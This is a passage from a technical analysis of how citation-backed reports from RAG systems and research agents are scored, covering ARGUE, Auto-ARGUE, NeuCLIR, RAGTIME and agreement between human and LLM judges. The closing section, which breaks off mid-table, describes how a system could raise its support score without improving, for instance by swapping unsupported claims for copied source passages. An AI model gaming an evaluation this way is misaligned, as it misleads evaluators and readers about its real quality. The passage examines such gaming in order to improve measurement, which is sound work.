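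A relevant sentence may add nothing new. About 81% of Crucible's sentences mentioned a nugget, but only 25% introduced relevant information that hadn't appeared earlier in the report.

### Paying for length

The 2003 pilot that Voorhees described dealt with padding by setting a length allowance. An answer got 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each listed fact it contained. Precision was 1 if the answer stayed within its allowance. Otherwise, it was:

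precision = 1 − (length − allowance) / length

An answer with four vital facts and two others from the list would have an allowance of 600 characters. If it ran to 1,000 characters, its precision would be 1 − 400/1,000 = 0.6.

TREC later called the listed facts that weren't vital "okay" nuggets. Including them raised an answer's length allowance but didn't count towards recall, which is a sensible way to treat information that a reader would welcome but doesn't need. NeuCLIR's assessors also marked their questions as vital or okay. An evaluator could list more okay questions so that fewer reasonable sentences match nothing.

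If the assessor overlooked a crucial fact and left it off the list, the allowance included no space for it, so stating it counted against an answer as much as padding of the same length.

### Judging relevance without a list of nuggets

A judge can also compare the text with the question itself, which avoids penalising useful facts that the assessor forgot to list. *AstaBench* (Bragg and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for AI research agents, takes this approach in ScholarQA-CS2, a set of computer science questions from real users. A language model judge reads the whole report and flags every paragraph that doesn't directly address the question. Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs it doesn't flag.

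The overall score is the average of answer relevance, coverage of the necessary points and two measures of citation quality. Off-topic material therefore lowers the score only moderately. A report with half its paragraphs off topic and full marks on everything else would score (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.875.

Judging whole paragraphs makes sense if systems tend to go off topic for a paragraph at a time, but it is less suitable for finding single off-topic sentences. The sentence about the railway station, for example, would probably go unnoticed in a paragraph about why the footbridge closed.

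Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, judged smaller units. They put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems, split the answers into statements and had GPT-5 label each statement by whether it helped to answer the question. These were their results for five research agents in August 2025:

| Agent | Statements per answer | Relevant statements | Relevant statements without support |
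|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 141.6 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 52.7 | 45.5% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 30.1 | 22.5% | 97.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Gemini deep research | 23.9 | 12.4% | 53.6% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues conclude that research agents often overwhelm readers with long answers of low relevance. But in their results, the agent with by far the longest answers also had the highest share of relevant statements, so length alone is a poor guide to how much of an answer is padding.

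The lowest relevance scores are hard to reconcile with the definition of an irrelevant statement. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe such statements as typically introductions and conclusions without factual content, such as "That's a great question!" Yet a score of 12.4% means that about 21 of the 24 statements in an average Gemini answer were irrelevant. It is unlikely that so many lacked factual content, so the judge may have applied the label more broadly, perhaps to background facts.

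Mistakes in this label would also affect the support score, because *DeepTRACE* measures support only for relevant statements, of which Gemini has about three per answer. Under this rule, unlike ARGUE's, an invented fact about the railway station would make the footbridge report less relevant but wouldn't affect its support score.

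## Turning the sentence verdicts into a score for the report

Once every sentence has a verdict, evaluators differ in which counts they divide to get a score and in how they average across reports. Either choice can change a score by more than the gap between two competing systems.

### The formulas side by side

The last column of the table applies each formula to the five-sentence footbridge report.

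| Measure | Formula | Footbridge report |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence precision | sentences rewarded / sentences rewarded or penalised | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Sentence support | sentences whose citations support them / sentences that have or need a citation | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Citation support | citations that support their sentence / all citations | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Citation relevance | citations to relevant documents / all citations | 2/3 = 0.67 |
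| Nugget coverage | nuggets answered with a supporting citation / all nuggets | 2/4 = 0.50 |

Sentence support is higher than sentence precision because of the railway station sentence. Citation support is higher still because the claim about eight months has no citation to check.

The scores for citation support and citation relevance are equal here only by coincidence. Story D supports its sentence but answers none of the councillor's questions. Story B is relevant because it contains the cost of the repair, but the report gets the figure wrong, so the story doesn't support the sentence. Only the citation to Story A passes both tests.

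"Citation precision" can mean either one. If every citation in a report pointed to a relevant document that didn't support its sentence, the report would score 1.0 by the definition that Lawrie and colleagues used at NeuCLIR and 0 on the ALCE and MAVIS benchmarks.

"Sentence precision" is also ambiguous, because Walden and colleagues use the name for sentence support rather than for the measure that Mayfield and colleagues defined.

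Evaluators who agree on a measure can still get different scores if some count citations and others count distinct documents. The film report cites document D2 twice, so six of its seven citations are relevant (0.86), but only five of its six cited documents are (0.83).

### Combining support and coverage in F1

To rank systems by a single number, RAGTIME and Auto-ARGUE use F1, the harmonic mean of sentence support and nugget coverage:

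F1 = 2 × support × coverage / (support + coverage)

The footbridge report scores 0.5 on both measures, so its F1 is 0.5. Using ARGUE's original precision instead of sentence support would lower the F1 to 0.4.

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two parts. A report with support of 0.9 and coverage of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5. A report that answers almost nothing therefore can't get a high score through near-perfect citations.

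This also affects which improvements are worth making. Suppose a system has a support of 0.8 and a coverage of 0.3, which gives an F1 of 0.44. Making every citation flawless would raise F1 to only 0.46, while raising coverage to 0.4 would raise it to 0.53. A developer trying to raise F1 will probably look for more answers and leave one sentence in five unsupported.

F1 gives sentence support and coverage equal weight, which may be the wrong priority for someone who has to act on the report. A report with support of 0.9 and coverage of 0.45 has an F1 of 0.6, and so does a report with those two numbers reversed. F0.5, a common variant, gives more weight to precision, which here is sentence support, and would score the two reports 0.75 and 0.5.

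The two parts of F1, support and coverage, also overlap. A bad citation on a sentence that answers the request can lower both, while one on an off-request sentence lowers only support.

### One report, scores from 0.44 to 1.0

The film report has five rewarded sentences, two that are supported but off-request, four excused repeats and five others that need no citation. The rules below differ only in how they count sentences, so the report's nugget recall is 0.6 under all of them.

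| Rule | Score | F1 with a recall of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ARGUE's original rule | 5/5 = 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Off-request sentences count as successes | 7/7 = 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Off-request sentences count as failures | 5/7 = 0.71 | 0.65 |
| The four repeats count as missing citations, and off-request sentences are ignored | 5/9 = 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Every uncited sentence fails, and off-request sentences count as successes | 7/16 = 0.44 | 0.51 |

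ARGUE's rule and the rule that counts off-request sentences as successes give the same score here only because the report has no penalties. If the citation on one of the five rewarded sentences had failed, ARGUE's rule would have given 4/5 = 0.80 and the other rule 6/7 = 0.86.

All nine failures under the rule with the lowest score, 0.44, are uncited sentences, and five of them are introductions and summaries. The evaluator found no bad citations, but a reader who saw only the score could easily conclude that more than half of the report was unreliable.

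F1 ranges from 0.51 to 0.75, varying less than the sentence scores because recall is the same throughout. Two evaluators who disagree about which sentences to penalise can therefore publish fairly similar F1 scores, and readers may not notice the disagreement.

### Reading a real score file

NIST's score file for the RAGTIME run lg_e2_3q5r3l covers 68 reports, a short one and a long one for each of 34 requests. Auto-ARGUE judged the sentences. The file gives enough totals to work out what happened to each of them:

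| Result | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Supported by the citations | 1,017 |
| Cited but not supported | 72 |
| Missing a citation at the first mention of a claim | 77 |
| Not counted | 191 |
| Total | 1,357 |

Sentence support is 1,017/1,166 = 0.872, excluding the 191 uncounted sentences. Citation support is 1,271/1,355 = 0.938. If the 77 sentences that lack a citation were also excluded, sentence support would be 1,017/1,089 = 0.934, almost as high as citation support.

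A developer who looked only at citation support would miss 77 of the run's 149 failed sentences, because those 77 have no citation to check. The two faults also need different fixes, since a system that cites the wrong document needs to check its sources better, while one that leaves out citations may need only clearer instructions about when to cite.

The 191 uncounted sentences make up 14% of the run. Sentence support would have been 1,017/1,357 = 0.749 if the evaluator had penalised them all, and 1,208/1,357 = 0.890 if it had counted them all as successes.

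ARGUE's original precision can't be calculated from this file. The run covered 441 of 1,086 nuggets, but the file doesn't record how many sentences answered a nugget, so rewarded sentences can't be separated from off-request ones.

The file also lists zero relevant citations for each of the 68 reports. These zeros can hardly be real, because the run covered hundreds of nuggets with supporting citations. They probably mean that nobody supplied the relevance data. NIST's file for another run, AMU1ENG, lists 171 of 250 citations (68%) as relevant.

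### How averaging changes the result

NIST's file for lg_e2_3q5r3l gives both the micro-average (from pooled counts) and the macro-average (the mean of the reports' scores).

| Measure | Micro-average | Macro-average |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence support | 0.872 | 0.840 |
| Citation support | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| Nugget coverage | 0.406 | 0.426 |
| F1 | 0.554 | 0.531 |

The macro-average for sentence support is lower mainly because the worst reports have few counted sentences. Seven reports, including the one on topic 1015, have a sentence support of 0.5 or less. They make up 10% of the reports but contain only 64 of the 1,166 counted sentences, or about 5%. Without them, the two averages would be much closer, at 0.899 and 0.890.

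These seven reports also contain 35 of the run's 77 missing citations. Of the 31 citations they do have, 28 support their sentences, so the two averages for citation support barely differ.

Long reports have more influence on the micro-average because they contain 62% of the counted sentences in this run, although they are only half of the reports. Lawrie and colleagues publish separate macro-averages for the short reports (0.832) and the long ones (0.848), which show that the run did about equally well at both lengths.

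The length of the question list has a similar effect on nugget coverage. In NIST's file for AMU1ENG, which covers 16 reports, the lists range from 7 nuggets to 111. Five requests have more than 100 nuggets each and together account for 530 of the 815. The run covered 24% of the nuggets on those five lists and 38% of the rest, so its micro-average (0.285) is lower than its macro-average (0.373).

For one of those requests, the run answered 27 of 111 nuggets and scored 0.24. For another, it answered 6 of 7 and scored 0.86. The first report may well have given its reader more information, so a coverage score is hard to interpret without knowing how long and detailed the nugget list was.

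These long lists make AMU1ENG's macro-average F1 (0.475) higher than its micro-average F1 (0.424), while lg_e2_3q5r3l has a higher micro-average. Comparing one run's micro-average with another's macro-average could therefore favour either run.

Weighting the nuggets by importance can change the result just as much. Walden and colleagues describe a version of nugget coverage in which vital nuggets count 1 and okay ones 0.5. The AMU1ENG file evidently uses other weights, because the 22 nuggets for topic 1007 have a total weight of only 6. The report on that topic covered 8 of the 22, a coverage of 0.36, but its weighted coverage is zero. On topic 1013, weighting raises coverage from 0.54 to 1.0.

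Macro-averages seem the better way to rank systems, because a user normally receives one report at a time and one long, well-sourced report shouldn't make up for several badly sourced ones. Micro-averages are more useful for measuring how often a system's sentences lack support.

### Averaging F1

A third way to calculate F1 for a run is to average support and coverage across the reports, then put the two averages into the formula. For lg_e2_3q5r3l, this gives 0.566, compared with 0.554 for the micro-average and 0.531 for the macro-average.

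Calculating F1 from average support and average coverage never gives a lower result than averaging the reports' own F1 scores, because it lets a strength in one report offset a weakness in another. Suppose one report has a support of 1.0 and a coverage of 0.2, and another has the reverse. Each has an F1 of 0.33, so the macro-average is also 0.33. But support and coverage both average 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.6, well above what either report scored.

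For the same reason, a run's macro-averaged F1 can be lower than both its average support and its average coverage without any error in the calculation. For example, Auto-ARGUE gave the short reports of one RAGTIME run, lg_e2_3q5r2l_mt_qw3, a support of 0.334, a coverage of 0.282 and an F1 of 0.241.

The human-assessed F1 in RAGTIME is below both support and coverage for nearly every run, which is much harder to explain. The organisers' own run, extractive_rag, has a support of 0.550, a coverage of 0.227 and an F1 of 0.145. A single report's F1 can be lower than its coverage only if its support is also lower than its coverage, and that should be uncommon in a run whose average support is more than twice its average coverage.

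Lawrie and colleagues don't explain these figures. The calculation may have left out the 2 in the F1 formula. Doubling 0.145 gives 0.290, a plausible macro-average given that the F1 of the two averages is 0.321. Such an error wouldn't change the ranking, but it would make the human F1 scores look much further below the automatic ones than they are.

### Reports with few counted sentences, or none

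Some reports are scored on very few sentences. In lg_e2_3q5r3l, the report on topic 1048 has 15 sentences, but only five count. All five are supported, so it scores 1.0 for sentence support. The report on topic 1088 scores lower, at 0.957, even though 44 of its 46 counted sentences are supported and it answers all 12 nuggets.

Five sentences are too few to show that the report on topic 1048 is better sourced. If every sentence independently had a 90% chance of being supported, a report with five counted sentences would get a perfect score 59% of the time, while a report with 46 would do so less than 1% of the time.

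This kind of luck affects ARGUE's original precision more than it affects sentence support, because precision also leaves out off-request sentences and so has a smaller denominator.

If a report contains only ignored sentences, its precision is undefined. Suppose a run has 20 reports, 16 with a precision of 0.8 and four with undefined precision. The run's macro-average is 0.80 if the evaluator leaves those four out, 0.64 if it scores them 0 and 0.84 if it scores them 1.

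Pooling the sentences avoids dividing by zero, but it has the same effect as leaving the reports out, because they add nothing to either total. Under both approaches, a report that answers none of the request and contains no errors doesn't lower the system's score. If the same report had one bad citation, it would have one penalised sentence and no rewarded ones, so it would score zero and lower the macro-average, even though it would be hardly less useful.

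Scoring empty reports as zero treats the two alike. This is unfair only if the collection contains no answers and the report correctly says little. An evaluator can prevent that by writing absence nuggets for such requests or by dropping those requests for every system.

### The NeuCLIR results for 2024

The 2024 NeuCLIR track is one of the few to report ARGUE's original precision, which it calls the "ARGUE score". Four teams submitted 51 runs, 17 for each document language, and human assessors judged the reports for 20 or 21 requests per language. The table shows five of the Persian runs. The track didn't publish an F1, so the one in the last column is calculated here from the ARGUE score and nugget recall.

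| Persian run | ARGUE score | Sentence support | Citation relevance | Nugget recall | F1 of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hltcoe-eugene-gpt4o | 0.872 | 0.919 | 0.918 | 0.303 | 0.45 |
| IDA_CCS_hybrid | 0.681 | 0.845 | 0.853 | 0.271 | 0.39 |
| jhu-orion-aggregated-w-claude | 0.519 | 0.650 | 0.945 | 0.213 | 0.30 |
| rfused_rgn_crp | 0.431 | 0.586 | 0.889 | 0.295 | 0.35 |
| irlab-ams-postcite-v | 0.087 | 0.147 | 0.389 | 0.058 | 0.07 |

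The top run, from Johns Hopkins University, had the highest ARGUE score in any language. Few of its sentences were faulty, but its nugget recall was 0.303, so it answered only about four of the roughly 14 questions on a typical list. The rfused_rgn_crp run answered almost as many with half the ARGUE score. That run also had a higher F1 than the run that used Claude, despite a lower ARGUE score, so ranking the two by F1 instead of precision would reverse their order.

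Nugget recall may understate how well these systems did, because a quarter of the questions had no answer in the Persian collection. If the organisers kept those questions in the denominator, recall could not exceed about 0.75. But they may have removed those questions, since Walden and colleagues describe all the NeuCLIR nuggets as answerable.

In all 51 runs, the ARGUE score is lower than sentence support. If off-request sentences account for the whole difference, the two scores reveal roughly how much of a run was off-request. If *A* is the ARGUE score and *S* is sentence support:

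off-request share = 1 − (1 − S) / (1 − A)

The formula works because the same penalised sentences are a larger share of the total when the off-request sentences are left out. For the best Persian run, it gives 1 − 0.081/0.128, so about 37% of the counted sentences were off-request. This is an estimate, because the published scores are averages over requests.

The same calculation helps explain why the order of two University of Waterloo runs depended on the measure. In the Chinese results, about 38% of the counted sentences in rfused_rgn_gpt4o were off-request, compared with about 9% in rfused_rgn_l70b. The GPT-4o run scored higher on sentence support largely because it had more supported sentences that answered none of the assessors' questions.

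The tables show top citation relevance scores above 0.9, while the overview's text puts them at about 0.3. The tables are more believable. Even the lowest of the 51 runs scored 0.389 in them, and the text's figure may have come from the nugget recall column, where the best score in each language was between 0.303 and 0.339.

The citations in most runs pointed to relevant documents, so the low nugget recall must have other causes. A system might, for example, take the wrong facts from a relevant document or cite several documents for the same answer. A better search engine would be the obvious remedy for developers if only 30% of citations pointed to relevant documents.

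Another column, "nugget support", is hard to reconcile with its definition. Lawrie and colleagues define it as the share of a report's nuggets whose sentences the cited documents support. The best Persian run scored 0.311, which would mean that its unsupported answers outnumbered its supported ones by about two to one. Yet its ARGUE score of 0.872 means that supported answers outnumbered all penalised sentences combined by nearly seven to one. The column probably uses a different denominator from the definition's, so it is safer not to draw conclusions from it.

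The tables also give standard deviations across requests, which help show how reliable a lead is. In the Chinese results, the Johns Hopkins run leads IDA_CCS_hybrid by 0.726 to 0.637, with standard deviations of 0.263 and 0.310. With 21 requests, the standard errors are about 0.06 and 0.07, so a lead of 0.09 could easily be luck. Comparing the two runs request by request would be a better test, but it can't be done from the published averages.

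In Persian, the same Johns Hopkins system has a standard deviation of 0.078, compared with 0.320 for the IDA run. Most of the Johns Hopkins reports scored close to their average of 0.872, while the IDA scores varied widely from one request to the next.

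## How far human and automatic judges agree

The standard deviations at NeuCLIR measure how much a run's score varies between requests, but not how much it depends on the judge. In RAGTIME, one run's short reports scored 0.934 for sentence support with Auto-ARGUE and 0.643 in a mostly human assessment.

### How assessors judge reports

For NeuCLIR, an assessor prepared each request before seeing any system's report. The assessor wrote a sample report and used it to decide which questions a good report should answer. After the systems submitted their reports, assessors read the relevant documents and all the cited documents, added any answers they had missed, and linked each answer to the documents that contained it.

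Lawrie and colleagues had the assessors judge support one document at a time, across all the reports that cited it. In a separate step, assessors matched sentences to the nugget questions without seeing whether the sentences had citations, so that a missing citation couldn't affect the matching. The organisers then combined the two sets of judgments to score each sentence.

Working document by document saves assessors reading time. It also subjects every system that cites a document to the same person's judgement, however strict. But rewarding a sentence depends on two separate decisions. If assessors got each one right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, they would get both right only 81% of the time.

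RAGTIME was harder to organise because each assessor could read English and only one of the other three languages. Lawrie and colleagues divided the work into four phases:

1. Assessors rated the documents in their languages and translated the useful facts into English.
2. Assessors turned these facts into nugget questions and answers, without needing to read the original documents.
3. Readers of each language checked the citations to documents in that language.
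4. Assessors matched the reports' sentences to the nuggets, both of which were in English.

Human assessment is expensive. A large TREC campaign can easily cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026), which provides data and software for testing automatic judges. RAGTIME's organisers could afford human assessment only for the short reports, so Auto-ARGUE alone scored the long ones.

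### What Auto-ARGUE asks a language model

Auto-ARGUE gives the language model a few worked examples and asks for a yes or no. It uses the model only for questions that it can't answer by looking something up. Walden and colleagues divided the questions like this when they tested the program on the NeuCLIR reports:

| Question | How Auto-ARGUE answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the sentence have a citation? | Looked it up in the report |
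| Does the cited document support the sentence? | Asked the language model |
| Does the document contain an answer to a nugget? | Looked it up in the assessors' records |
| Does the sentence give that answer? | Asked the language model |
| Does an uncited sentence need a citation? | Asked the language model |
| Is this the first time the report makes the claim? | Asked the language model |
| Does the sentence correctly claim that information is missing? | Skipped, because every nugget had an answer |

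The program can also combine answers from several sentences. Some nuggets require every listed answer, such as the names of both companies that repaired a bridge, and a report can give one name early and the other later. Others require only one, and RAGTIME treated all its nuggets this way.

Walden and colleagues compared the program's rankings of the 51 NeuCLIR runs with the assessors' rankings. They also tested whether one run in a pair was reliably better than the other, once with the human scores and once with the program's, and counted how often the two tests agreed. They report good agreement on both measures, especially sentence support. In a revised version of the paper, they add two tasks from the TREC 2024 RAG track and again report good agreement on rankings.

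In the NeuCLIR test, Auto-ARGUE used questions and answers that people had written, and people had also identified the documents containing the answers. The results therefore show how well a program can apply an assessor's list of questions and answers, but not whether it could write one.

### GPT-4o and the NIST assessors

*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares individual labels as well as rankings. The comparison used 10,907 sentences and cited passages from 45 submissions on 36 topics. GPT-4o received one sentence and one passage at a time and labelled the support as full, partial or none.

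On 22 topics, NIST assessors judged the same pairs from scratch. The table shows how their 6,742 labels compared with GPT-4o's:

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Partial | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| Full | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

The labels matched in 56% of cases. Two judges assigning labels at random in these proportions would match about 34% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by giving 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Here kappa is (0.56 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34), or about 0.33, which is modest.

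GPT-4o was more often lenient than strict compared with the human assessor, giving a higher label in 31% of cases and a lower one in 13%. Its "partial" label was the least reliable. The assessor agreed with it only a third of the time and more often found no support at all.

This leniency raises scores. If full support counts as 1 and partial support as 0.5, GPT-4o's labels average 0.64 and the assessors' average 0.53. If only full support counts, as in RAGTIME, the averages are 0.46 and 0.41. Giving no credit for partial support roughly halves the gap because much of the judges' disagreement is over partial support.

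On the other 14 topics, assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and the share of matching labels rose to 72%. Some assessors may have accepted labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves, and the topics were different, so the rise doesn't show that GPT-4o was more accurate on those topics. The assessors still lowered about 20% of the labels and raised about 8%.

### Why rankings agree better than labels

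The two judges agreed much more closely on which submissions were best. The table gives Kendall's tau for weighted precision and weighted recall, first for whole runs and then for individual answers:

| | Judged from scratch | Judged after seeing GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Runs, weighted precision | 0.884 | 0.792 |
| Runs, weighted recall | 0.892 | 0.822 |
| Individual answers, weighted precision | 0.470 | 0.611 |
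| Individual answers, weighted recall | 0.539 | 0.671 |

If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings is (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 0.884 therefore means the judges agreed on which of two runs was better about 94% of the time. For individual answers, a tau of 0.470 means they agreed about 74% of the time.

Human and automatic judges agree more on how runs rank than on individual sentences, because averaging over many answers cancels some random errors. A judge that is equally lenient towards every system also leaves the ranking unchanged. Neither effect helps a reader tell whether a particular sentence has support.

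When assessors saw GPT-4o's labels, they agreed with it more on individual answers but not on the ranking of runs. This may be because an average over 14 topics is less stable than one over 22.

### What an independent reader decided

When an assessor and a model disagree, the assessor may be wrong. Thakur and colleagues therefore had another person judge 537 such disagreements, about 15 per topic.

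| Assessor's original label | Agreed with GPT-4o | Agreed with the assessor | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given from scratch | 51% | 31% | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Given after seeing GPT-4o's label | 52% | 37% | 0.27 | 0.07 |

These kappas are low partly because Thakur and colleagues chose only cases where the original labels differed, so the independent reader could match at most one of them. The kappas therefore can't be compared with the 0.33 for all 6,742 cases.

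GPT-4o's overall advantage is also smaller than the results suggest. Where the assessor and GPT-4o gave the same label, a third reader would agree with both or with neither, so only the 44% of cases in which they differed can favour one of them. GPT-4o's lead of 20 percentage points in those cases amounts to about 9 points over all the judgments made from scratch (0.44 × 20).

There was also only one independent reader, who was lenient and found full support in half of the cases. The assessors had found no support in 47% of the same cases. A stricter reader might have agreed with the assessors more often.

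GPT-4o was sometimes clearly more accurate than the human assessor. In one case, the assessor found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift became less naive as she matured, but the cited passage quotes someone who describes her as "way less naive". GPT-4o labelled the sentence partially supported, which looks right.

Human assessors and GPT-4o tended to make different mistakes. The assessors missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes marked a claim as fully supported when the passage didn't contain it, perhaps because they already knew it was true. GPT-4o didn't distinguish police from security specialists, overlooked unsupported details at the end of a sentence, and marked sentences as partially supported by passages that only shared their theme.

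A second model is a poor way to catch such mistakes. On the disputed cases judged from scratch, Llama 3.1 405B had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. The two models may have agreed because they made the same errors.

The judges checked only the first citation of each sentence, so the study can't show how well GPT-4o would judge later citations, or whether it can recognise that two passages support a sentence together. In the longer account of the study, Thakur and colleagues say they informally observed that GPT-4o did better when it saw one passage at a time. The passages were also short, typically 500 to 1,000 characters, whereas a RAGTIME citation points to a whole news story.

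### The missing judgments at RAGTIME

RAGTIME's organisers wanted people to judge all the short reports without help from a language model, so they could test Auto-ARGUE against the results. The assessment required 25,032 support judgments, but a mistake in distributing the work left 7,961 of them (32%) undone. The organisers made the missing judgments with GPT-5 Mini, so the scores they label "human" are partly automatic.

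To check the model, Lawrie and colleagues had it judge 1,000 citations that human assessors had already judged. The assessors had accepted about 81% of the citations that the model accepted (precision 0.815), and the model accepted about 81% of those that the assessors had accepted (recall 0.814). Lawrie and colleagues got similar agreement when they checked a small sample of the assessors' work themselves, so replacing the model with another person might not have improved agreement much.

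They also calculated two extreme versions of the scores. The optimistic version treats every missing judgment as supported, and the pessimistic version treats every one as unsupported. The table shows how closely the ranking based on GPT-5 Mini's labels agrees with each, again using Kendall's tau:

| Measure | Optimistic version | Pessimistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence support | 0.482 | 0.905 |
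| Nugget coverage | 0.818 | 0.998 |
| F1 | 0.770 | 0.999 |

Using GPT-5 Mini's labels gave almost the same ranking as rejecting every unjudged citation. Lawrie and colleagues conclude that the model is very strict, but the validation sample doesn't support this, because equal precision and recall mean that the model accepted as many citations as the assessors did. Perhaps the unjudged citations were unusually poor, or something went wrong when the organisers added the labels.

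Whatever their cause, the missing judgments may have lowered the scores considerably. If they were spread evenly across the runs and GPT-5 Mini rejected all of them, a run with one citation per sentence and no faults would score only 17,071/25,032, or 0.68. The best human-assessed sentence support in the multilingual task, 0.643, came from a team that averaged one citation per sentence. Under these assumptions, assessors would have accepted about 94% of the citations they judged in that run.

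### Whether citation accuracy is nearly solved

Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems that include reasonable checks. Auto-ARGUE's scores fit this conclusion, since ten multilingual runs scored above 0.9 for sentence support on short reports. The human-assessed scores do not fit it, because more than a third of the sentences fail even in the best run.

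| Run | Support: Auto-ARGUE | Support: human-assessed | Coverage: Auto-ARGUE | Coverage: human-assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cru-ablR-PlaidX- | 0.934 | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.178 |
| cru-ablR- | 0.961 | 0.559 | 0.362 | 0.174 |
| extractive_rag | 0.771 | 0.550 | 0.498 | 0.227 |
| las_ag_round_robin | 0.732 | 0.312 | 0.426 | 0.232 |

The missing judgments could explain nearly all of the gap in the first row, but probably not the gap in the last row. The team behind las_ag_round_robin also averaged one citation per sentence. Even if the highest possible score were 0.68, that run's 0.312 would correspond to a support of only 0.46, far below Auto-ARGUE's 0.732.

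The evidence therefore doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved. The best systems may be close, but others clearly aren't. The organisers could settle much of the question by recalculating sentence support from only the 17,071 human judgments.

Auto-ARGUE's coverage scores are also about twice the human-assessed ones. One reason may be that the program credits nuggets in sentences that fail its own support check, while the human assessment counts a nugget only if the sentence containing it has support. For example, Auto-ARGUE gave Central South University's run v1_qwen a sentence support score of 0.004 but a nugget coverage score of 0.223.

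Oddly, the human-assessed ranking by nugget coverage correlates better with Auto-ARGUE's ranking by F1 (0.704) than with its ranking by coverage (0.549), presumably because F1 also depends on support.

### Agreement across runs and on single reports

On the short RAGTIME reports, the Auto-ARGUE and human rankings of runs by sentence support had a tau of 0.663. Lawrie and colleagues call this a strong correlation, though the two rankings order about one pair of runs in six differently. Among the multilingual runs, extractive_rag ranks fifth by human-assessed support but 22nd by Auto-ARGUE. The top run in the human ranking is seventh in the Auto-ARGUE ranking.

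| Measure | Kendall's tau, ranking of runs | Pearson's r, scores on single topics |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence support | 0.663 | 0.440 |
| Nugget coverage | 0.549 | 0.604 |
| F1 | 0.622 | 0.607 |

The two columns use different statistics, so 0.663 and 0.440 aren't directly comparable. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and its square is the share of the variation in one set that the other can account for. For sentence support on single topics, that share is only 0.44², or 19%. Auto-ARGUE's support score for one report is therefore weak evidence of what an assessor would decide.

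Near-ties could explain some of the disagreement over runs, since small errors can swap two runs with almost equal scores. Lawrie and colleagues checked this with a version of tau that gives less weight to such swaps. The correlation for sentence support fell to 0.521, so the two assessments must also differ on runs whose scores are further apart.

Nobody has tested Auto-ARGUE against human judges on RAGTIME's long reports. Its rankings of systems on the short and long reports agree well for sentence support (tau 0.849) but less well for nugget coverage (0.583). The organisers suspect that noise in the automatic scoring causes some of the difference. The rankings could also differ because some systems make better use of the extra space.

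### Changing the model or the formula

Farzi and colleagues ran Auto-ARGUE's prompt for checking support with Llama 3.1 70B instead of Llama 3.3 70B. They also changed the score to leave out uncited sentences. Their ranking of RAGTIME runs had a tau of only 0.465 with Auto-ARGUE's official ranking.

That is lower than the 0.663 between Auto-ARGUE and the human assessment, although the two comparisons may not have covered the same reports. Pearson's r was 0.800, so the new scores still broadly followed the official ones. Farzi and colleagues attribute the differences to the model version and the formula. Anyone who publishes automatic scores should state both, and rescore all the systems if either changes.

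A simple formula can agree with the official ranking more closely than a language model does. Farzi and colleagues also tested judges on DRAGUN, a TREC track whose systems help readers decide how far to trust a news article. A formula based on matching words and length had a tau of 0.531 with the official ranking. A prompt written for DRAGUN, which asked the model how well each report helped readers judge an article's credibility, reached 0.395 using Llama 3.1 and 0.432 using Qwen2.5.

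*Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes another judge for DRAGUN, whose prompt follows the assessors' instructions and includes labelled examples. Its ranking of 33 runs had a tau of 0.678 with the human ranking, but on a different task, in which systems proposed questions and the judge compared them with the assessors' list. The result can't be compared directly with the other three, and it doesn't show how well the judge would check citations.

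Most of these comparisons used models much weaker than the best now available. Stronger models should make fewer reading mistakes than GPT-4o did, but their measured agreement with people may improve less, because a model that reads a passage correctly will still disagree with an assessor who misread it. A better test would have several people settle each disputed case before comparing the model with their decision.

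Good agreement on past systems may not carry over to new ones. Dietz and colleagues cite a relevance judge whose tau with human rankings fell from 0.89 to 0.63 when the systems being ranked included components of language model judges.

### What each kind of judge can be trusted with

An automatic judge with a fixed model and prompt can separate good runs from poor ones when the gap is large and the scores cover many requests. It also helps developers find suspicious sentences quickly. It shouldn't be used to choose between two runs with similar scores, or as the only check on a report that someone will act on.

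A single human reader isn't a reliable final authority on a sentence either. People still need to decide what a report should contain and check how strict an automatic judge is. For an important report, two people should read the sources independently and discuss any disagreements.

To estimate how many of a system's citations are sound, an evaluator can combine a program with a human sample. Suppose people find that the program accepts 81% of sound citations and 19% of unsound ones. If *q* is the share of all citations that it accepts, then:

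estimated share of sound citations = (q − 0.19) / (0.81 − 0.19)

If the program accepts 70% of a system's citations, the estimate is 0.51/0.62, or 82%. If it accepts 30%, the estimate is 18%. Errors like these pull every score towards 50%, so good systems look worse than they are and poor systems look better.

The correction works only if the program makes the same kinds of errors on each system. The evaluator should therefore draw the human sample from all the systems being compared and check whether the program is more lenient towards some of them.

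## How a report can raise its score without getting better

A system may benefit from a lenient judge or a gap in the scoring rules without anyone intending to cheat, for example if its developers keep whichever version scores best.

Suppose a report has ten cited sentences with one claim each, and the sources support seven of them. The system can change the other three in several ways:

| What the system does with the three | Sentence support | What the reader gets |
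|---|---|---|
| Leaves them alone | 7/10 = 0.70 | Three unsupported claims |
| Replaces them with passages copied from the sources | 10/10 = 1.00 | Three copied passages, useful or not |
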